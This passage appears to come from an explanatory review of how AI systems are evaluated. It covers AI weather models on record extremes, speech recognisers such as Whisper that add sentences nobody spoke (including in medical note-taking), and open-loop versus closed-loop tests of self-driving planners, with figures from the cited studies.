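In the earlier example, both forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, but one is smoothed to 60% of the true variability and the other has full variability. If the distributions are bell curves, then when the weather is 3 standard deviations above normal, the smoothed forecast averages 1.08 standard deviations above normal and the other averages 1.8. The table gives their root-mean-square errors when only certain outcomes count.

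| Outcomes scored | Smoothed forecast | Full variability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 standard deviations above normal | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| 3 standard deviations above normal | 1.98 | 1.44 |
| 4 standard deviations above normal | 2.60 | 1.79 |

The smoothed forecast scores better across all weather but worse on extremes, and the gap on extremes widens as they grow. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern, but neither forecast here has a ceiling, and one is a constant multiple of the other.

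*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. An ideal forecast of the mean is the average of high and low possible outcomes. If an evaluator keeps only the outcomes above a threshold, their average must be higher than the forecast, so the forecast looks too low. For a given forecast situation, raising the threshold never reduces this shortfall. A growing shortfall is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot extrapolate. The proof doesn't show that the AI models can extrapolate. Real data also mix many forecast situations, so the measured shortfall may not follow this pattern exactly.

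The argument by Wessel and colleagues is also incomplete. A run drawn at random from the possible futures would fall short of record outcomes by as much, on average, as the mean does, because it contains no extra information about which future will happen. HRES gains from being unsmoothed only if it also follows the actual weather more closely than a random draw would. There are signs that it does, since on heat records HRES was above the average of the Centre's own set of forecasts more than 80% of the time, whereas a random draw from a well-calibrated set would be above that average about half the time.

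Selecting events by outcome can favour a model that exaggerates, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma, so Zhang and colleagues added two checks. First, they selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use had forecast a record. Second, they shifted all forecasts up or down, which can offset smoothing, and compared the resulting hits and false alarms. HRES did better in both checks, so selection alone does not explain their result.

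### Scoring the probabilities instead

A forecaster can avoid choosing between the mean and a single run by giving probabilities. Weather services usually do this with an ensemble, a set of forecasts called members that represent different possible futures. If 10 of 50 members exceed a record, the forecast probability of breaking that record is 20%.

Probability forecasts need a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

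$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Lower is better, and the lowest value is at $q=p$. Overstating the risk costs as much as understating it by the same amount.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a quantity such as temperature by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,x)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}\big]^2dz$$

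Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be $z$ or lower, and $\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}$ is 1 if the actual temperature $x$ is $z$ or lower and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted version starts the integral at a temperature fixed in advance, such as the old record, so only the forecast for the extreme range counts.

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast centred on 41 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, at a place where the record is 40 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the ordinary CRPS and the weighted CRPS are both about 1.45. If it reaches only 38 °C, the ordinary score is 2.44. The weighted score is 0.60, because the forecast gave a high probability to a record that didn't happen. It would also be 0.60 at 30 °C, because the weighted score ignores differences below the record.

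Suppose an alarmist forecaster moves the centre of the forecast up to 43 °C. The weighted score improves from 1.45 to 0.23 if the temperature reaches 43 °C, but worsens from 0.60 to 2.44 if it stays at 38 °C. An evaluator who scores only the days that broke a record would count the improvement and miss the false alarm. The threshold-weighted score remains proper because it includes every day and its threshold does not depend on the outcome.

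### Probabilistic models on record heat

Wessel and colleagues applied these scores to two probabilistic AI models from Google, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast that they call WeatherGen. They compared the models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, both as issued and after a standard statistical correction of its average and spread. They looked at temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, and again counted a temperature as a record if it was above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

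| Forecast | Heat records above every member | Brier score gain over the uncorrected ensemble, 3 days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Same, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The first column shows that a user of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble would have had no warning from any member for about two records in five. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every member had forecast, even 12 hours earlier, while the AI models still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

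But the first column also selects cases by their outcome, so it can favour forecasts that exaggerate. The corrected ensemble matches WeatherNext 2 in that column partly because it forecasts too many records. The Brier score penalises those false alarms, and both AI models do clearly better on it. The correction also shows that much of the physics-based ensemble's problem was that its members were too similar. A forecasting service can partly fix this without replacing the model.

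Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a wider test with four AI ensembles on a coarser grid. It covered cold and wind as well as heat, with forecasts two to ten days ahead. They measured how far each event exceeded the 1979–2021 record, in units of the local year-to-year variation. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved the weighted CRPS for heat by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at two units beyond it. Their advantage was smaller in longer-range forecasts but did not disappear.

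The larger gain is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 cases in 2022 were two units beyond a heat record, and some probably came from the same heatwaves. The physics-based ensemble also forecast such events about eight times as often as they happened, so the AI models gained a lot by raising fewer false alarms. At the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases without a new record. On the records that did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Raising fewer false alarms is useful, but it is different from giving better warning of an actual record.

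For cold, the AI models mostly kept their lead over the physics-based ensemble, and at two units beyond the record WeatherNext 2 had about half the ensemble's weighted error on events that happened. The AI models did less well on wind. In forecasts two days ahead, three of the four beat the ensemble by 16–19% at the record, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse than the ensemble. Ten days ahead and two units beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat the ensemble on the weighted CRPS.

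### Which dataset counts as the truth

There is no perfect map of past weather to score these forecasts against. Two common references are ERA5 and HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast. HRES-fc0 has a finer grid than ERA5 and comes from a newer version of the Centre's model. In the data that Wessel and colleagues used, ERA5 had 622,799 record cases in 2022 and HRES-fc0 had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

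Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5, the dataset those models were trained on, and HRES against HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. The table shows root-mean-square errors for forecasts two days ahead. ERA5 determines which cases count as records.

| Model | Heat records, error against ERA5 (°C) | Heat records, error against HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind records, error against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind records, error against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
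|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

On heat, HRES ranks last when scored against ERA5 and first when scored against HRES-fc0, for the same forecasts and events. When each model is scored against its usual reference, HRES has an error of 0.87 °C and GraphCast 1.42 °C, so HRES appears to win easily. Changing the reference also reversed the balance of hits and false alarms for heat records. HRES won when Zhang and colleagues scored all models against HRES-fc0, but the table suggests that ERA5 might have given the opposite result for heat.

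The wind result is more robust because HRES has the smallest error on observed records against both ERA5 and HRES-fc0. But selecting cases by outcome still favors HRES. When Van Velthoven and colleagues looked only at cases where both HRES and a given AI model had forecast a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5, and results against HRES-fc0 were mixed.

The results also depend on the reference data. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the two AI models they tested lost most of their advantage on record-breaking values, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. The team therefore also compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither model had trained on directly. The AI models again did better than the physics-based ensemble, but by less than in the main test. WeatherNext 2 improved the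 Brier score for records by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days. For the AI models, 50–52% of station records were above every ensemble member, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble, a much smaller gap than in the main test.

The practical warning from Zhang and colleagues applies to anyone who treats a map from one of the older models as the weather to expect. In the repeated 2020 comparison, ERA5 contained 2,676 wind records, while FuXi's ten-day forecasts contained 38. The replies show that the warning does not extend to probabilistic models' heat forecasts, at least in 2022 and compared with this version of the physics-based ensemble. They do not settle the question for wind, and neither reply tested extreme rain.

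It is also unclear whether AI models can forecast weather unlike anything in their training data. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a model trained on global data has seen many such days. Wessel and colleagues point to a more direct test, in which researchers remove the extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and check whether it can still forecast them.

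## Speech transcription that adds sentences nobody said

Speech recognition programs turn recordings into text. Their errors range from a misspelt name to a whole sentence that nobody spoke, and the standard score measures both by the number of wrong words.

### Word error rate

To calculate the word error rate (WER), software lines up the program's transcript with a human one, called the reference, using as few edits as possible. It then counts the words that the program replaced (substitutions, $S$), left out (deletions, $D$) and added (insertions, $I$), and divides by the number of words in the reference, $N$. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) gives the formula as

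$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}\times 100\%$$

Word error rate counts "Katherine" for "Catherine" as one substitution, a missing "not" as one deletion, and an invented threat as one insertion per word. It weights each of these errors equally, regardless of what the words mean or whether a reader would notice the mistake.

Suppose a test has 100 segments of 20 words each, and a program makes 80 small errors in the 2,000 words, so its word error rate (WER) is 4.0%. If it also adds "If she comes back here again I will kill her" to one segment, the ten extra words raise the WER to 4.5%, as would ten misspelt names.

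Some failures instead raise the average sharply. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested a Malay version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognition model, on real Malaysian speech. Its WER was 60.7%, but dropping the roughly 1% of clips in which it got stuck repeating itself lowered that to 33.9%. A reader would spot such a loop immediately, yet it raises WER far more than a believable invention does.

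### The *Careless Whisper* study

In 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues made the best-known measurement of invented speech, published as *Careless Whisper* (2024). They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive, with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group.

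"Careless Whisper: Speech-to-Text Hallucination Harms" tested Whisper on every audio segment in April 2023 and again in May. Made-up text tends to change from one run to the next, so software flagged segments where the two Whisper transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. In one segment, the speaker mentioned only bread and peanut butter, but one run added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other added one about egg wash.

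Manual review confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invented text that was the same in both runs. The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the team judged 38% of these harmful. Some added violence, such as a passage about killing people after a remark about an umbrella. Others made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated a video presenter thanking viewers.

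Invented text appeared in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses probably explain part of the gap, since a voice detector found no speech in 41% of the average aphasia segment, compared with 15% in the control group. In a regression that included both factors, a larger share of silence predicted invented text, while the remaining effect of aphasia was not significant at the 5% level. But within each group, segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia), so silence is a weak predictor of which segments will contain it.

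When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments through Whisper in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance alone cannot explain this drop, because 125 of the 187 had failed in both earlier runs. The team credits an update to Whisper. They also ran the segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison favoured the other services, because the team had selected the segments for Whisper's failures and other services might fail on different ones.

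### Why the text continues when the speech stops

Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into numerical features, and a decoder, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the decoder estimates

$$p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},a)$$

the probability of each possible next token $w_t$, given the text so far and the audio $a$. If the audio contains no speech, it says little about the next word, and the estimate depends mostly on which words usually follow one another in the training transcripts. The decoder can stop only by choosing an end marker, which Zolkepli argues is what Whisper does worst.

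The outputs fit this explanation. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 4,421 real clips in which a voice detector had found no speech. The model produced words for nearly all of them, and 53.6% of its outputs exactly matched an entry in a list of stock phrases such as "thank you for watching".

However, a speech recogniser can stop following the audio without producing fluent invented text. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of two NVIDIA recognisers. Disabling the last block of the encoder produced garbled or repetitive text that no longer followed the speech. A language model that judged 354 outputs from these experiments found no fluent inventions. Neither recogniser uses the same kind of decoder as Whisper, and one does not take its previous words into account.

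### Medical note-taking

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that hospitals were using Whisper despite this flaw. For the story, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*. According to the version in Fortune (2024), developers said that Whisper tended to invent text during pauses, background sounds or music. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool that the company Nabla had fine-tuned on medical language. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where inaccuracy could have serious consequences.

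Tom's Hardware's *Concerns about medical note-taking tool raised after researcher discovers it invents things* reports that a University of Michigan researcher told the Associated Press he had found made-up text in 80% of the transcripts he inspected. This may be compatible with the 1.4% in *Careless Whisper*, which is a rate per segment of about ten seconds. If each segment independently has a 1.4% chance of containing made-up text, a 17-minute recording of 100 segments has a 76% chance of containing some.

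The use of such tools has since grown, and many doctors now use AI scribes, which transcribe a visit and then write a medical note from the transcript. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) reports that hospitals across the United States are adopting them, and cites a study of five hospitals in which the heaviest users saved more than half an hour of work a day. It also quotes the safety researcher Raj Ratwani, who said no federal safeguard exists to vet scribe software.

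Ontario's auditor general found that AI scribes from all 20 approved vendors produced inaccuracies in procurement tests, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. The responsible minister replied that these errors occurred in testing, not in real appointments, although about 5,000 doctors in the province were using scribes. In England, a patient group reported that a scribe had recorded nerve damage that the scan summary had ruled out, according to Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*.

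These reports show that false statements still get into medical notes. The reports are weak evidence about transcription itself, because the software can also introduce errors when it writes the note, and the Ontario finding combines fabrications with wrong and missing information.

### Measuring inventions separately

The simplest test uses audio without speech, where the correct transcript is empty and any text is invented. WER cannot score such a clip on its own because $N$ is zero. The result depends heavily on the clips and on what counts as text. For Whisper large-v3, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier rate of 40.3%, while Zolkepli found words in the transcripts of 61.9% of room-noise recordings and 97.0% of music clips. Counting a lone full stop as text raised both of Zolkepli's figures to 100%. *AURA* (2026) therefore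 reports the rate with and without outputs that contain only punctuation.

Newer systems also fail this test. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text on 25.2% of noise-only files, compared with 4.5% for the model the paper introduces.

For recordings with speech, *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) defines the hallucination error rate (HER) as the share of clips whose transcript contains a hallucination. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, classifies each transcript by comparing it with the reference transcript.

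| Model | Audiobooks, WER | Audiobooks, HER | Medical dialogue, WER | Medical dialogue, HER | Supreme Court, WER | Supreme Court, HER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 19.2% | 4.5% | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Whisper tiny | 7.6% | 1.7% | 32.8% | 16.8% | 38.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 37.1% |
| wav2vec2 | 6.5% | 0.0% | 47.9% | 13.7% | 32.6% | 14.8% |

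Whisper large-v3 had almost the same word error rate (WER) on medical dialogue as on Supreme Court speech, but its hallucination error rate (HER) was more than three times as high on the court speech. On medical dialogue, Qwen2-Audio had about half the WER of wav2vec2 but a much higher HER, so a clinic that chose between them by WER would have picked the model that hallucinated more.

The judge's decisions are uncertain, though. GPT-4o mini agreed with human raters 60% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. It also receives only the texts, so it may label a badly misheard sentence as an invention. An automatic rule can easily make the same mistake. Sayed and colleagues flagged transcripts that shared no four-word sequence with the reference or were far too long, then had a language model check each one under a strict definition. The model confirmed only 1 of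 185 flagged outputs from one recogniser and 8 of 116 from the other. Most of the rest were ordinary errors in short sentences.

Human listeners provide better evidence. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and marked any text with no phonetic basis in the audio. Two people labelled each clip, and a third settled disagreements. The first two usually agreed (kappa = 0.87), so people seem to agree more easily on invented words than on invented details in brain scans.

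All seven models tested, including three from NVIDIA, invented text on between 21% and 44% of the clips. This contradicts the earlier conclusion that only OpenAI's models had the problem. The rates do not apply to ordinary recordings, because Barański and colleagues chose clips on which the models disagreed. On average, a model's ten most common invented phrases made up 55% of its inventions, and many were as harmless as "okay". But GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of each model's inventions as severe, and some occurred in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%.

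### Silence detection, decoding limits and fine-tuning

A voice activity detector can remove stretches without speech before transcription. Whisper also has decoding thresholds that reject text when the estimated probability of silence is high, the word probabilities are low, or the text is too repetitive. Zolkepli agrees that these measures help but notes that vLLM, a common program for running models on servers, does not offer Whisper's thresholds. A list of forbidden phrases is easy to add, but it would also delete a "thank you" that someone actually said.

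Other remedies change the model or its internal activations. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reduced inventions on non-speech audio by over 80% without loss of accuracy on speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted Whisper's activations while it ran. For large-v3, this cut the rate of inventions from 86.9% to 27.3% but slightly raised WER on speech.

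A model can also add few words to silence because it outputs too little text in general. The Malay version of Whisper with the looping problem had been trained partly on non-speech audio, and it added words to only 9.3% of clips of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But when a synthetic voice spoke phrases that models often invent, the Malay model transcribed only 41.1% of them correctly, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

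Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on non-speech audio with empty transcripts and on the stock phrases spoken aloud with correct transcripts. In 33 pairs of training runs, adding the spoken phrases reduced invented text on real non-speech audio in 31 and improved recognition of the phrases in 32. The best version produced words on 47.8% of that audio, down from 99.9%, and recognised 82.7% of the phrases.

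This is the most convincing of the remedies because it tests for both errors, but it made transcription less accurate. The word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and the average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 0.31 to 0.40. The spoken phrases in the test came from the same synthetic collection as those in training, so the gain on real voices may be smaller.

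### The case for word error rate

Once somebody has transcribed the test recordings, anyone can compute a new model's WER in seconds and get the same result, provided they treat spelling and punctuation the same way. An HER computed with a commercial language model can change when the provider updates that model. WER also penalises omissions, which a test on silence cannot detect. A program that never outputs anything would invent nothing on silent recordings, but its WER on speech would be 100%.

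Word error rate (WER) works well for ranking systems on clear, ordinary speech. Systems rarely invent text there, as the audiobook results show, so two models differ mostly in the ordinary mistakes that WER counts. *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, 2025) proposes more detailed scores mainly because WER fails to distinguish kinds of error under degraded and challenging conditions.

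### Whether lower error rates have meant fewer inventions

Atwany and colleagues found that larger Whisper models generally had both a lower WER and a lower HER, with diminishing gains at the top. Zolkepli compared Whisper large-v2 with large-v3 and measured a drop in WER on audiobooks from 4.5% to 3.5%. On audio without speech, the improvement was uneven. The share of clips with invented words fell from 85.7% to 61.9% for room noise, in a test of only 42 clips, but only from 98.7% to 97.0% for music.

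The link between word error rate (WER) and invented text is weaker across model families. In the *HALAS* data, Whisper large-v3 had the lowest WER, at 31.5%. CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, had a WER of 41.1% but slightly fewer clips with invented text (21.4%, compared with 23.8% for large-v3).

There is least evidence about the recordings that matter most to a clinic. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) points out that researchers have largely tested detection scores on non-speech or synthetic audio because they lack human-labelled real speech. *HALAS* helps fill this gap, but it covers only difficult clips of English business calls, and its annotators excluded clips without speech, where Whisper invents the most text. To estimate how often a current scribe adds something a patient never said, people would need to listen to a random sample of whole consultations,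 including the pauses.

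## Driving systems tested on recorded drives

When a speech recogniser makes a mistake, the rest of the recording stays the same. When a driving system makes one, the car ends up somewhere else and has to make its next decision from there. Developers test the planner, the part of the system that decides where the car should go, in two main ways:

- In an **open-loop test**, the planner receives a recording from a car with a human driver and proposes a path for the next few seconds. Software compares this path with the one the human took. The recording then continues unchanged, whatever the planner proposed.
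- In a **closed-loop test**, a simulator moves the car as the planner directs, so the planner's next input depends on what it has just done.

Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable and use real camera images. But the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats their scores only as auxiliary indicators, because the tests cannot measure whether a planner recovers from its own errors.

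### Average displacement error

The usual open-loop score is the average displacement error, the mean distance between matching points on the two paths:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\hat{p}_k-p_k\rVert$$

Here $\hat{p}_k$ is the planned position at moment $k$ and $p_k$ is the human driver's position. On nuScenes, a popular set of 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore, the moments are half a second apart. Papers report the error over one, two and three seconds, and the mean of those three.

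Suppose a human driver going 50 km/h brakes at 4.2 m/s² for a stopped lorry, while the planner would have kept going. After three seconds, the two positions are 19 m apart, and the average distance over the six points is about 8 m. In a test of 1,000 clips, this failure to brake adds 8 mm to the average error, the same as planning a path 8 mm further from the human one in every clip.

The score also counts any departure from the human path as an error, even a safe one. Suppose half of all drivers pass a fallen crate 2 m to the left and half pass it 2 m to the right. A planner that always goes left is off by 0 m half the time and 4 m the other half, for an average of 2 m. A planner that drives straight into the crate is always off by 2 m, so it gets the same score. If the distances were squared, the planner that hits the crate would score better, for the same reason that blurry images do.

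### How errors compound

Every clip in an open-loop test starts with the car on the human driver's path. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much trouble this can hide. Their argument concerns a program that learns by copying an expert:

1. In situations that the expert also reaches, the program makes an error with probability $e$ at each step.
2. An error can lead to a situation that the expert never got into, so the training data contain no example of what to do. In the worst case, the program then makes an error at every remaining step.
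3. Over $T$ steps, there are $T$ chances to make the first error, and each can spoil up to $T$ steps. The expected cost is therefore at most about $e\times T\times T=eT^2$.

Judging by its open-loop error rate alone, a planner that makes ten decisions a second and gets 0.1% of them wrong would be expected to make 0.1 errors in ten seconds of driving. In the worst case, the expected number is about 4.9 in ten seconds and about 19 in 20 seconds.

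Errors may accumulate more slowly in real driving. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the total error grows only in proportion to $T$. But this holds only if $e$ is the error rate in situations that the program itself gets into, which an open-loop test does not measure. Their training method, DAgger, lets the program drive, has the expert label each situation it reaches with the right action, adds these examples to the training data and retrains the program. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) used a version of this method on SimLingo, a camera-based planner that came closer to collisions in simulation than in its training data. SimLingo's closed-loop score rose by 5.3 points out of 100.

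### Planning without cameras on nuScenes

In 2023 two teams showed that a system needs little input to get a good open-loop score on nuScenes. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network whose only input was 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The benchmark derives this command from where the human driver went next.

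The network's average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. VAD's planned paths had fewer collisions, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference is only two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check was also crude. At its usual half-metre resolution, it falsely detected collisions in about 2% of the human drivers' own paths. Zhai and colleagues called their network an impractical toy that could not drive on a real road.

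In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions from the input, objecting that these came from a human driver. They also introduced a measure of the share of planned paths that cross a kerb or other road boundary.

| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Paths crossing a road boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
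| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, with cameras and car's motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with cameras and car's motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, without the car's motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

When given blank images, VAD detected no objects, but its average error rose by only 9 cm. When Li and colleagues instead gave it a speed 50% higher than the car's actual speed, the error rose to 3.20 m. They blame the data for much of this, since 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead.

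The new measure revealed the weakness of the network without cameras, but a planner can score well on it by barely moving. When VAD received data indicating that the car was stationary, it planned to stay almost where it was, and its boundary crossings fell to 1.23%. UniAD's optional step for moving the planned path away from other road users lowered collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% in one version of the planner but raised boundary crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

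### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored the same planners in both kinds of test on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. The simulator gives the planners the exact positions of the roads and other vehicles, so perception errors don't affect the scores. All scores run from 0 to 100.

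| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, traffic reacts | Closed loop, traffic replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| Human driver's recorded path | 100 | 80 | 94 |

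IDM is a formula, more than twenty years old, for following the car in front at a safe distance. In one example, it chose a different lane from the human driver, which badly lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open started in the human's lane, but its small errors compounded until it drove off the road.

A planner's open-loop score is only loosely related to how well it drives. PDM-Hybrid is PDM-Closed with a learned correction to the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but left the closed-loop scores unchanged, because nuPlan's controller does not use that part of the path.

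The closed-loop ranking may favor planners with hand-written rules, because PDM-Closed chooses its path with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's score. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) adds that IDM may have an unfair advantage when the simulated traffic also follows IDM. However, IDM did equally well with replayed traffic, so this advantage can't explain why the rankings disagree.

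### How well newer scores predict closed-loop driving

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test between the two kinds. The planner proposes one path of four seconds, and a simple simulation follows it among the recorded traffic. The score depends on what happens along the way instead of the distance from the human path:

$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, $DAC$ for staying on the road, $TTC$ for keeping a safe time to collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress. Causing a crash can reduce a clip's score to zero, but the final result is an average over clips, so one crash in 1,000 clips lowers it by at most 0.1 points out of 100.

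Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator with video-game graphics. Its driving score is the percentage of each route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Under one of the two protocols in use, each infraction for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.7, so two of them reduce it to 0.49 of its value, slightly more of a reduction than for hitting a pedestrian. A planner that hits a pedestrian on one route and drives the other 219 perfectly still scores 99.8.

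*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results to see how well open-loop scores predict the Bench2Drive driving score. Displacement error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven planners. The negative sign is expected, since lower error should go with better driving, but a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance. The NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight planners.

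That is a large improvement, but much of it comes from separating weak planners from strong ones. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is only 0.6. SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM results of the eight for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but ranked fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but that is doubtful because the protocol behind these figures reports slow driving separately and allows more time per route. The planners also differed in sensors and training data, and a single planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

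An open-loop score may be more useful for comparing versions of one system. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo team's finding that open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship within one family of models, but not between families. Training directly on open-loop scores is riskier. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites closed-loop studies in which such training made planners progress faster but reduced their safety margin.

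The second version of NAVSIM tests recovery from errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it works:

1. The planner proposes a four-second path from a real recording, and the simulation scores it.
2. The planner then plans again from about a dozen computer-generated views, prepared in advance, which show the scene from points near where the human driver ended up.
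3. The second score gives most weight to the views closest to where the planner's own first path ended.
4. The final score is the product of the two.

Across 83 planners, this score accounted for 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 70% for the best single-stage score. It needs 13 planning runs per scene instead of 80. *LaWanle* (2026) objects that the planner never sees a view that its own plan produced, so the test covers at most one step of compounding error.

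### Simulators as imperfect models

A closed-loop score is only as good as the simulator behind it. Simulators can be wrong about what the car sees, how it moves and what other drivers do:

- **Images.** *LaWanle* leaves out CARLA tests because a planner can overfit to the game graphics and the few scripted scenes. In Bench2Drive, according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), the planners have even seen the test towns during training.
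- **Movement.** *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) notes that the same steering or braking command moves a real car differently, because of its tyres, wheelbase and delays in its controls.
- **Other drivers.** Replayed cars can't react to the car under test, so they sometimes simply drive into it, as *NuPlan* (2021) acknowledges. Simulated drivers that do react follow simple rules. On nuPlan, the human driver's own path scored 94 with replayed traffic but only 80 when the traffic reacted, and PDM-Closed scored 92. It is hard to believe that PDM-Closed drives better than the human did, so part of that gap probably comes from the simulator.

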